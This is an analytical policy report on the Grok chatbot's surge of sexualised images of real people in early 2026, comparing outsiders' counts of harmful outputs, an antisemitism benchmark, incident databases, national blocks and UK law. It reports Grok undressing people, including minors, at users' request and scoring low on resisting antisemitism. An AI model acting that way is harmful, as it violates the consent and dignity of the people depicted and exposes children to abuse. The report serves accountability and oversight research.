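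The breach is a good argument for keeping documents only briefly and asking few people for them. It is a weaker argument against all checks, because without them the provider has only the date of birth that a child typed. Predicting age first and checking documents only on appeal keeps most users' documents out of the system, but it requires analysing how users behave.

Adults also have a right to lawful sexual expression, and teenagers have a legitimate interest in information about sex and relationships. Requiring proof of age can deter an adult who doesn't want a record of using an erotic chatbot. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, so age checks for sexual material are not unconstitutional in themselves. That law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so it is harder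 to say whether a state could require age checks for a general chatbot that occasionally writes a love scene.

OpenAI's approach partly meets this objection because people who refuse to verify can still use the rest of the service. OpenAI describes its rules for minors as stricter thresholds in particular areas, including sexual content and emotional reliance, which would allow its chatbot to refuse a teenager a sexual role-play but still answer a question about contraception.

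Another criticism is that age checks leave the design of companion chatbots unchanged. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions repeatedly. Some had received sexual content they had not asked for, which no age check would have prevented. The participants came from online communities devoted to these products, so their experiences don't show how common the problem is. They rejected both prohibition and deregulation.

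Removing sexual role-play for everyone would protect the minors whom age-detection systems miss, but Eom and colleagues note that adult users were distressed when Replika did this in 2023. A provider that wants to keep the feature can require adults to turn it on and first prove their age with a document. Then only people who want erotica have to show a document, and a teenager whom the prediction model mistakes for an adult still doesn't get access.

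## How can outsiders count harmful outputs?

Only the provider can search the full record of its chatbot's outputs. Outsiders rarely see it, so they copy the replies that the chatbot publishes, send it their own requests, or collect reports of harm. Counts made in these ways supplied much of the public evidence against Grok, but they varied widely. Around New Year 2026, estimates of the sexual images Grok was posting on X ranged from about one a minute to 190 a minute.

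### What each method can establish

Copying public replies is the best way for an outsider to estimate how many harmful outputs a chatbot has produced. This works for the @Grok account, which answers in public, but not for the standalone app. It also depends on the platform allowing it. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the site. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues note that an appeal was pending in January 2026.

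Outsiders can also test private products by sending their own requests. The tester knows what the chatbot received, so the result shows whether the safeguards stop that request. For example, reporters testing Grok told it that the people in their photographs had not consented. Such tests don't show how often real users make these requests. A chatbot that fails every test may still produce few harmful outputs if hardly anyone asks for them.

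Reports can reveal harms that neither of these methods reaches. In January 2026, researchers at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, saw dark web users sharing topless pictures of underage girls and saying that Grok had made them (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). A count of images on X would have missed these. But the only evidence linking the pictures to Grok was the users' own claim, and a handful of reports cannot give a total. Many complaints also leave no public record. One student whose photograph two strangers had altered with Grok said that she and her friends reported the images to X and never received a response.

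### Six counts of Grok's images

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used an AI tool to label a random sample of the images Grok had posted on X. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They also found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

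In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini to label 20,000 images. The images were collected without filtering for content, but Bouchaud does not describe them as a random sample. According to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted Grok's undressed images over 24 hours and compared Grok with five leading websites for such images, which averaged 79 an hour.

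Two smaller counts came earlier in the surge. Reuters journalists reviewed ten minutes of public requests around midday on the US East Coast for *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). The news site Indicator cites an estimate from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material. Copyleaks called the estimate "conservative".

| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
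|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Indicator, citing Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexual images in the stream Copyleaks observed | About 1 a minute |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests; Grok fully granted at least 21 and partly granted 7 |
| The Star, citing Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
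| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3.0 million |

The two largest counts give similar totals for the images Grok posted. The Center's total is 4.6 million over 11 days, and The New York Times's is 4.4 million over nine of those days. They differ more on how many images were sexual, and much of that difference comes from their definitions. The Center included men and children, and counted any photorealistic person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of the Center's images, counting only women would reduce the share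 it classed as sexual from 65% to about 53%, which is half the difference between the two counts' percentages.

Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, the highest share of all the estimates, but her hourly count of them is well below the Center's average of about 11,400. If the 85% applies to the day she studied, she saw roughly 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the Center's total works out at 17,500. Either Grok produced unusually few images that day or her collection missed more than half of the images. An hourly rate from a partial collection is best read as a minimum, as is the one a minute that Copyleaks saw.

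The Reuters count is a poor basis for estimating a daily total. Scaled up, the 28 requests that Grok granted at least in part would come to about 4,000 a day, far below the Center's daily average of 273,000. The journalists were looking for one kind of request, near the start of the surge, and said they could not determine its full scale. Their count is more useful for showing how quickly such requests can disappear. Most of those they tallied were gone from X within 90 minutes, so a researcher who collects posts days later can miss many of them.

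All six counts cover only what appeared on X. Nobody outside xAI has a comparable figure for the app and the website, and xAI had no reliable figure to give the Canadian regulator.

The Center's three million may also include images of invented people and of users who wanted a swimwear picture of themselves. Its researchers did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so the total is not an estimate of non-consensual images. Bouchaud did collect requests, and found that in 97.5% of the replies mentioning @Grok, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. Those replies include ordinary questions as well as requests for images, but the figure makes it likely that most edits were of somebody else's picture. In one thread, teenagers posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests such as "depict me as a ballerina", and other users then told Grok to put them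 in bikinis or sexual poses.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate labelled 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images (64.975%) as sexualised. Its estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualised images implies that Grok had posted about 4,621,000 images overall, so each image in the sample represents about 231.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different share. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the usual 95% interval is

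p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.64975 and n = 20,000, the margin of error is ±0.66 percentage points. If the labels are right, the total is therefore between about 2.97 and 3.03 million.

The Center's estimate of 23,338 for children is scaled up from only 101 images, or 0.505% of the sample. The same formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which is much wider relative to the estimate.

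These intervals account for chance but not for labelling mistakes. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for its tool. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged images that belong in the category. With that score, the tool might catch every sexualised image but be wrong about 9.5% of those it flags, which would make the true total about 2.7 million. Or it might flag only sexualised images but miss 9.5% of them, which would make the total 3.3 million. That range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling, so a larger sample would have added little.

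For children, the errors probably make the estimate too low. Staff checked by hand that the person in each image was clearly under 18, which removes false alarms. But they could not catch images that the AI-assisted search had missed, and they would not have counted a 17-year-old who could pass for 19. Bouchaud's manual search found a lower rate, 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among 20,000. That search covered an earlier period and only the 2% of images in which Gemini classified somebody as looking 18 or younger.

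The 23,000 is not a count of child sexual abuse material either, because the Center's definition includes swimwear and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal images.

### When a sample contains no violations

A researcher who finds nothing harmful in 3,000 random outputs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harmful outputs above about 1 in 1,000. If one output in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An account that posts 4.6 million images in 11 days could therefore still be posting about 4,600 harmful ones.

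If a random sample contains no violations, dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 outputs without a violation, including when a provider samples its own logs. Smaller samples can easily miss violations. Grok's images of children made up about one image in 198, so a random sample of 600 would have contained none of them about one time in 20.

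### Comparing chatbots on antisemitism

Antisemitic text is harder to count than bikini images, because its meaning depends on context. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) used test requests to compare six chatbots. For its first AI Index, people and AI models graded more than 25,000 chats in 37 sub-categories, according to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Each chatbot had 4,181 chats between August and October 2025, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. The formats were survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation.

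| Chatbot | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

With this many chats, chance can't explain Claude's 59-point lead over Grok. It could explain DeepSeek's one-point lead over Gemini, since it could shift each score by about 1.5 points if the chats were independent.

The scoring criteria are more open to criticism. JNS, a Jewish news service, reports that a model scored higher if it refused an antisemitic request and explained why, and lower if it complied. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. A chatbot could lose points for summarising a hateful document accurately and without comment, even if the user needed a neutral summary. Grok recognised bias at high rates in the survey format, according to Ground News, but scored zero on some other parts of the index.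 This suggests that it could often identify antisemitism but still fail to resist it.

The index also covers hostility to Zionism and extremism in general. People often disagree about whether a given statement against Zionism is antisemitic, so each score depends partly on how the ADL classifies such statements. The models did better on traditional antisemitism than on anti-Zionist tropes, and a separate score for each would be easier to interpret.

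The ranking is also dated. According to Ground News, the ADL tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the ADL called the models "evolving". The ranking is good evidence of how the models responded in the autumn of 2025, but it does not show how much antisemitic text real users received then, because the ADL chose the requests.

### What incident databases count

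Incident databases collect reports of harm from every kind of AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the best known. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. It held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

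These totals can't be treated as counts of individual harms. The OECD's monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a week later may become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an entry like that can represent thousands of conversations.

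Entries about Grok show other problems. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all three million images non-consensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had said explicitly that it did not assess consent. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026) records the publication of the ADL's index, so anyone counting entries about Grok would count a benchmark as an incident, along with the events of July 2025.

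Mengesha and colleagues argue that even an accurate count of reported harms would combine how readily people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. Their self-harm example separates the amount of use from the rate of harm. They use OpenAI's published figures, ChatGPT's user numbers and chatbots' shares of web traffic to estimate that US conversations in which users raised suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number of these that were harmful rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, even as the number of people at risk grew. The estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

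### Do duties after release take effect when harm occurs?

Three studies from 2026 use these databases to examine what companies do after something goes wrong. The most relevant, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compares 480 incidents since 2020 with rules on monitoring and reporting. It found no sign in 77.1% of them of the post-market monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Among incidents serious enough to require a report to the authorities, it found no evidence of a report in 82.9%. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually after outside pressure.

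Outsiders discovered 456 of the 480 incidents. Of the 24 that companies found themselves, 87.5% at least partly met the Act's monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of those outsiders found. This comparison is partly circular, although the study presents it as a strong argument for internal monitoring. A program coded the incidents by searching for keywords and checking how each one was discovered, so a company that found its own fault was counted as showing some evidence of monitoring.

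The study's label "non-compliant" doesn't imply that anyone broke the law, because the EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024 and its monitoring duty doesn't apply to every chatbot. The study also left out cases of malicious misuse, which could exclude people using Grok to undress strangers in photos. It shows that the public record seldom contains any trace of monitoring, but a regulator with access to internal documents might find more.

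Allmendinger and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty because they matched incidents to public securities filings. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or afterwards. For discrimination and toxic content affecting groups, the undisclosed share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since, so companies now routinely warn investors about such outputs. Only 23 incidents led a company to revise its text to mention what had happened. The study could not cover private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

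In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) start with 9,705 database entries, each paired with one news article, and classify the responses reported in 6,893 of them. Their categories include denial, restrictions, lawsuits and compensation. They do not check whether a company did what it announced or whether it worked. Their method would therefore count X's statement of 14 January as a restriction on Grok, regardless of what reporters' later tests found.

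All three studies depend on news coverage and share its biases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic, in English and plainly the work of AI. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral, which describes @Grok almost exactly. A nudified picture that one pupil makes of another in a private app may never reach a reporter, so the databases probably exaggerate the difference between public and private chatbots. They also make internal monitoring look rarer than it is, because a fault that a company quietly finds and fixes seldom becomes news.

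Outsiders can also look for harms in social media posts, which can appear before any journalist takes an interest. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it flagged 575,000 as being about AI harms. Some came from people who said they had been targeted after Grok let users undress people in photographs and publish the results. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, whereas most of the people Grok undressed were women. When the researchers checked 50 of the flagged posts, only 70% were about AI harms.

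News reports and Reddit posts can't show what share of the public has been affected. For a harm as widespread as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from providers and platforms.

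## What does a national block on a chatbot achieve?

A national block is a government order that stops people in a country from reaching a website or app, usually by making internet providers refuse the connection. A government can impose one without knowing how many harmful images a chatbot has made. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January 2026, and eleven days later its regulator had recorded only 17 complaints, including one it filed itself, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). Indonesia and the Philippines also blocked Grok that month over sexual images of real people, and all three governments restored access within about three weeks. X and xAI made promises in response to the blocks, but the blocks did not fully cut off Grok inside X, and it is doubtful that they caused the main changes to the product.

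### Three blocks in one week

Indonesia acted first, on Saturday 10 January. VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* gives the legal basis as Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires anyone who runs an online service to ensure that it does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the rule covers facilitating, a chatbot's provider cannot escape it by pointing out that users typed the requests. Legal Literacy's *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X* explains that if an operator ignores an order to remove material, the minister can cut off the service or tell internet providers to do so.

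Before Malaysia blocked Grok, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent X Corp. and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X Corp.'s replies dealt mainly with how users could report images, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). MCMC objected that the replies "failed to address the inherent risks" in the tool's design. The objection was fair, because users can report an image only after Grok has made it.

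In the Philippines, the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) asked the telecoms regulator on 16 January to block Grok nationwide within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). It invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, but the Supreme Court had struck down that Act's express blocking power in 2014, so the legal basis looks weaker than Indonesia's. X had just announced its 14 January restrictions, but Renato Paraiso of the government's cybercrime centre told AFP that they would make no difference: "We cannot make decisions based on announcements" (Khaleej Times, *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*).

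| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10 January to 1 February | 11 to 23 January | 16 to 21 January |
| Authority | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | MCMC | DICT, through the telecoms regulator |
| Laws cited | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998; Online Safety Act 2025 | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012; Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009 |
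| Target | "The Grok application", with no list of services | Grok's website and mobile app, but not X as a whole | Grok's website and standalone platform |
| Enforcement | Ministry's power to cut access or instruct internet providers | Order to internet providers | Order to internet providers |
| Company's promise | A written plan for stronger safeguards, limits on some features and stricter enforcement | Confirmation that the required safeguards were in place | An end to image manipulation, or tighter limits on it, depending on the agency |
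| Terms of restoration | Continued checks and a threat to block again | Continued monitoring | Continued monitoring |

### What people could still reach

When the Philippines blocked Grok, customers of the telecoms company Globe who tried to open grok.com saw a security warning because their browsers received a certificate from Globe's own blocking address. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reports that the regulator's earlier blocks of unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges produced the same error. Someone with a VPN can avoid the block because their traffic passes through another country and the local provider never sees a request for grok.com.

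Grok is harder to block inside X because X encrypts its traffic. An internet provider can see that a customer is using X but not whether they are reading posts or asking @Grok to edit a photograph. *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok* (Venzon, 2026) reports that Paraiso acknowledged Grok remained available on X and that the government could only block websites. BitPinas describes connection errors when people opened the chatbot in X's mobile app, so the block may have disrupted part of Grok inside X.

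Indonesia's block was patchy at first. Ashri (2026) reported in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia* that the newspaper Kompas still got answers from Grok, on both Grok's website and X, at 7 am on Monday 12 January. Image tools worked only for paying users, but xAI had imposed that limit on the @Grok account everywhere. Many Indonesian users of X also complained that direct messages had stopped working. Nobody established the cause, but if it was the block, the government had interrupted private conversations while Grok was still running.

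All three governments' blocks therefore did not cover the public account that had caused most of the outcry. X's own restrictions of 14 January covered the account but not the standalone app and website. For about a week, the two sets of measures together probably protected people in these countries better than either would have alone. That ended when the governments lifted their blocks, which restored access to the app and website.

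A block also protects people only from users in their own country. A man in London or Texas could still find an Indonesian woman's photograph on X, and her friends in Jakarta could see whatever he made @Grok publish.

### Did the blocks change Grok?

The 9 January paywall came before any of the blocks. Malaysia's notices may have contributed to it, but complaints from many other governments that week may have too.

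The rule against putting real people into revealing clothing is a better candidate, because X announced it four days after Indonesia's block. Yet X had other reasons to act by then. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of 10% of turnover, and the European Commission threatened to intervene after finding the paywall inadequate, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU and UK attack X for sexual deepfakes generated by Grok*. California's attorney general announced an inquiry on the day X changed the rule. Ireland had not blocked Grok, but X told an Irish minister that it had stopped Grok on X worldwide from removing or reducing people's clothing, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise.

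The Philippine block is a cleaner test because it came after that change, so any further concession by xAI is easier to attribute to the block. The cybercrime centre said that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Filipinos would then have lost image editing altogether. But DICT described only tighter restrictions on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's policies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). If DICT's description is right, the block added little to what X had already announced.

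Japan and Canada did not try to block Grok. On 9 January, Japan's Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. A week later the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not replied. Her next step would have been administrative guidance, which is not binding, and Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no penalties. Malaysia's first notice, by contrast, got an answer in four days, and X's representatives met the communications minister ten days after the block began. Two countries are too few to prove that a threat produces faster replies, but it very likely makes some difference.

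Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 10 January that the government was not considering a ban on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada completed the investigation described earlier in this report, but not until June, too late to protect anyone during the surge. It produced a detailed public account of who ran each form of Grok and which risks the companies had failed to assess. None of the three blocks led to a similar account before access returned.

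India made a different threat, telling X to stop the misuse or risk losing its legal protection for what users post, according to VOI. Il Sole 24 Ore reported on 12 January that hundreds of accounts had been deleted there. Deleting accounts punishes some of the people who made the requests, but the tool can still fulfil new ones.

### How governments checked the promises

Paraiso had refused to rely on announcements, but the Philippine block lasted only five days. By 19 January, DICT was calling the immediate problem resolved without saying what xAI had fixed, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). The department based that conclusion on information from xAI, although Paraiso later said that officials had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. Its secretary, Henry Aguda, had also offered xAI an endorsement if it protected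 Filipinos, saying "you can use us as a reference in other countries", according to Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*. Such an endorsement would be useful to a company under investigation elsewhere, so there is good reason to test the product before giving one.

Malaysia restored access after receiving what MCMC called "initial confirmations" from X, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. The day before, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, had told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit or obscene images.

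Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. X assured the ministry on 13 January that nobody would be able to use Grok's features to make pornography, according to Asia News Network's *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes*. Two weeks later the minister, Meutya Hafid, was still waiting for certainty that Grok would comply, The Star reported in *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter setting out its plans. In ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, a senior official called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would keep checking whether X carried out the plans. Indonesia got more in writing than its neighbours did, but it still restored access on the basis of X's plans.

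Later tests give good reason to doubt the promises. Reuters repeated its test in late January, days after Malaysia and the Philippines restored access, and Grok still granted most of the requests. That test took place outside Malaysia and did not involve nudity, so it does not directly contradict Fahmi. In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, which is harder to reconcile with his assurance unless xAI was running a stricter version in Malaysia.

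The regulators could have run such a test themselves, since Reuters had needed only a few days and photographs of its own reporters. If officials had sent 300 varied requests from local connections to each form of Grok and received no sexualised images, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about one such request in 100 would succeed. They could have repeated the test every month and used the results to decide whether to block Grok again.

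On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not properly inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, so the authority did not have to rely on internet providers to block it.

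The authority published a list of conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. Anyone in Italy could see whether these changes had been made. A promise that a model will not produce certain images is much harder to check this way. Even Italy's visible conditions had limits, since a child could confirm a false age.

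### What a block costs

Speed is the best argument for blocking. Indonesia blocked Grok two days before Ofcom opened its investigation, while the image tools on Grok's website were free and nearly unrestricted. Governments with suitable laws can block a chatbot without waiting for new AI rules. Trajano (2026) points out in *Grok* that all three countries already had experience of blocking pornography, gambling or illegal sales, which gave them the legal powers and the practical means.

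Blocking also gives a government leverage over a company with no office or assets in the country. The company can ignore a fine, but the government can still order local internet providers to block its service. How much a block hurts the company depends on the market. Ashri cites an estimate of 25.2 million X accounts in Indonesia in early 2025, the third-highest number in the world, so X had a strong reason to keep the dispute from spreading to the whole platform. Aguda said that Grok had relatively few users in the Philippines, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov't moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*, so blocking it there disrupted little lawful use but also put little pressure on xAI.

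A block still deprives people of lawful uses of the chatbot. The orders covered the whole standalone chatbot, including its answers to ordinary questions, to stop one image function. xAI could have switched off that function in a single country, but an internet provider could not. This is a reason to support a block while the company refuses to act, but a block is much harder to justify once the company has disabled the function and someone has checked.

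Some users will also move to other tools. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, supported the block but told Ashri that the government should extend it to nudification apps, of which researchers had counted 19. When Kompas asked rival chatbots to put a person in a bikini, ChatGPT objected but Gemini produced an edit. Trajano adds that if each government blocks on its own terms, people will remain unprotected wherever safeguards are weakest. He recommends common standards across Southeast Asia.

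The danger of censorship lies more in the power to block than in its use against Grok. A ban on sexual images of people who never agreed to them suppresses very little that anyone has a right to say, although Musk called attempts to block Grok or X censorship. But Indonesia's regulation reaches much further. The government used it in 2022 to block Yahoo, PayPal and the gaming platform Steam for not registering, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia blocks Yahoo, PayPal, and gaming websites over new licensing rules* (2022). Article 9, the provision cited against Grok, could even cover information about how to use a VPN, as the American digital rights group EFF warned in *Indonesian Court Allows Internet Blocking During Unrest, Tightening Law Enforcement* (2021).

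Turkey had already used such a power against Grok for political reasons. On 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's worst antisemitic posts, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of the chatbot's content because it had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey that can lead to four years in prison. Some of Grok's replies were crude abuse that a careful provider would have filtered, but the same law covers criticism that a chatbot should be free to repeat. A provider that promises to obey local law everywhere, as Musk did for Grok in January, would have to suppress the criticism as well as the abuse.

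## Do UK and EU platform safety laws reach a chatbot?

The UK and the EU each already had a law requiring large platforms to look for dangers in their own services. Neither blocked Grok, but each opened an investigation of X within a month of the surge in sexual images. Both laws apply to Grok where it works inside X. A chatbot with its own app or website is a harder case, and in the UK much of what it produces in a private conversation falls outside the law. By early December 2026, neither investigation had led to a ruling.

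### What the Online Safety Act requires of X

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, applies mainly to search services and to user-to-user services, where people come across what other users post. X is a user-to-user service. Ofcom's public page on the Grok case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), sets out the duties involved.

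Since 16 March 2025, X has had to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on its service. The Act also requires a fresh assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation, and SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) lists this requirement among the points Ofcom would examine. The duty already applied when image editing, Grok Imagine and the "Edit Image" button appeared. X could argue that these were not significant changes, but that is hard to defend for a button that let people alter strangers' photographs.

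X must also take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering "priority illegal content", which covers offences that Parliament thought serious enough to require prevention as well as removal, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. If such content gets through, X must minimise how long it stays up and remove it swiftly once it knows about it. Separate duties to protect children include "highly effective" age checks for pornography.

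The case is likely to depend largely on what was proportionate. The sharp drop in @Grok's sexual images in January suggests that an effective measure had been available all along. Ofcom's codes of practice may be less help. When Ofcom opened the case, the measures it cited from the codes included easy reporting and complaints procedures and properly trained moderation teams. These suit a site where people upload pictures, but they give little guidance on whether a platform should offer a tool that makes pictures.

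The illegal content duties can cover @Grok's replies even though the company's own software produces them, because the Act treats content that a user generates or shares with an automated tool as that user's content. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reproduces a statement in which X's Safety account likewise warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. If the pictures count as content from the users who requested them, they are the kind of content that the Act requires X to control. The user's guilt does not release X from that duty, any more than it would if the user had uploaded an illegal video.

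Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with revenue above £180 million. In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can ask a court to order "business disruption measures", which require payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

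### Why a standalone chatbot can fall outside the Act

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

Grok searches the web, and at the time it could generate pornography, so the standalone service was not wholly exempt. But a picture that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally in scope only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with other users of the chatbot. For pornography, the provider's duty is to check ages. If a man privately asks a standalone chatbot for a pornographic picture of a real woman, the Act requires the provider to make sure that he is an adult, but does not require it to refuse. Making or requesting such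 a picture has been a crime since 6 February, but the police enforce that law, not Ofcom.

Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, but it was still considering an investigation of xAI's age checks. The entry in Digital Policy Alert's (2026) timeline that lists xAI as outside Ofcom's jurisdiction is therefore too broad.

X's "Edit Image" button, which sent pictures to xAI's website for editing, shows how artificial the law's boundary can be. Ofcom can examine X's decision to add the button and the spread of the edited pictures, but not the editing itself, where Grok either fulfilled or refused a request to undress someone.

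The exception for shared content may matter more than it seemed to in February. In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website. A picture that strangers can open there is closer to user-generated content than one that stays in a private chat, but Ofcom's February statement does not settle whether that makes part of the website a user-to-user service.

### The plans to close the gap

The UK government promised on 16 February 2026 to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Act.

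The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, follows the government's approach. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) explains that section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. The Crime and Policing Act does not itself impose the new duties on chatbots. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026, and Winston Taylor did not expect new duties before 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) similarly concluded that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots.

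On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals cover media generators and coding tools as well as one-to-one chatbots, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation runs until late January 2027, more than a year after the surge, and ministers must then draft regulations and put them to Parliament before the gap closes.

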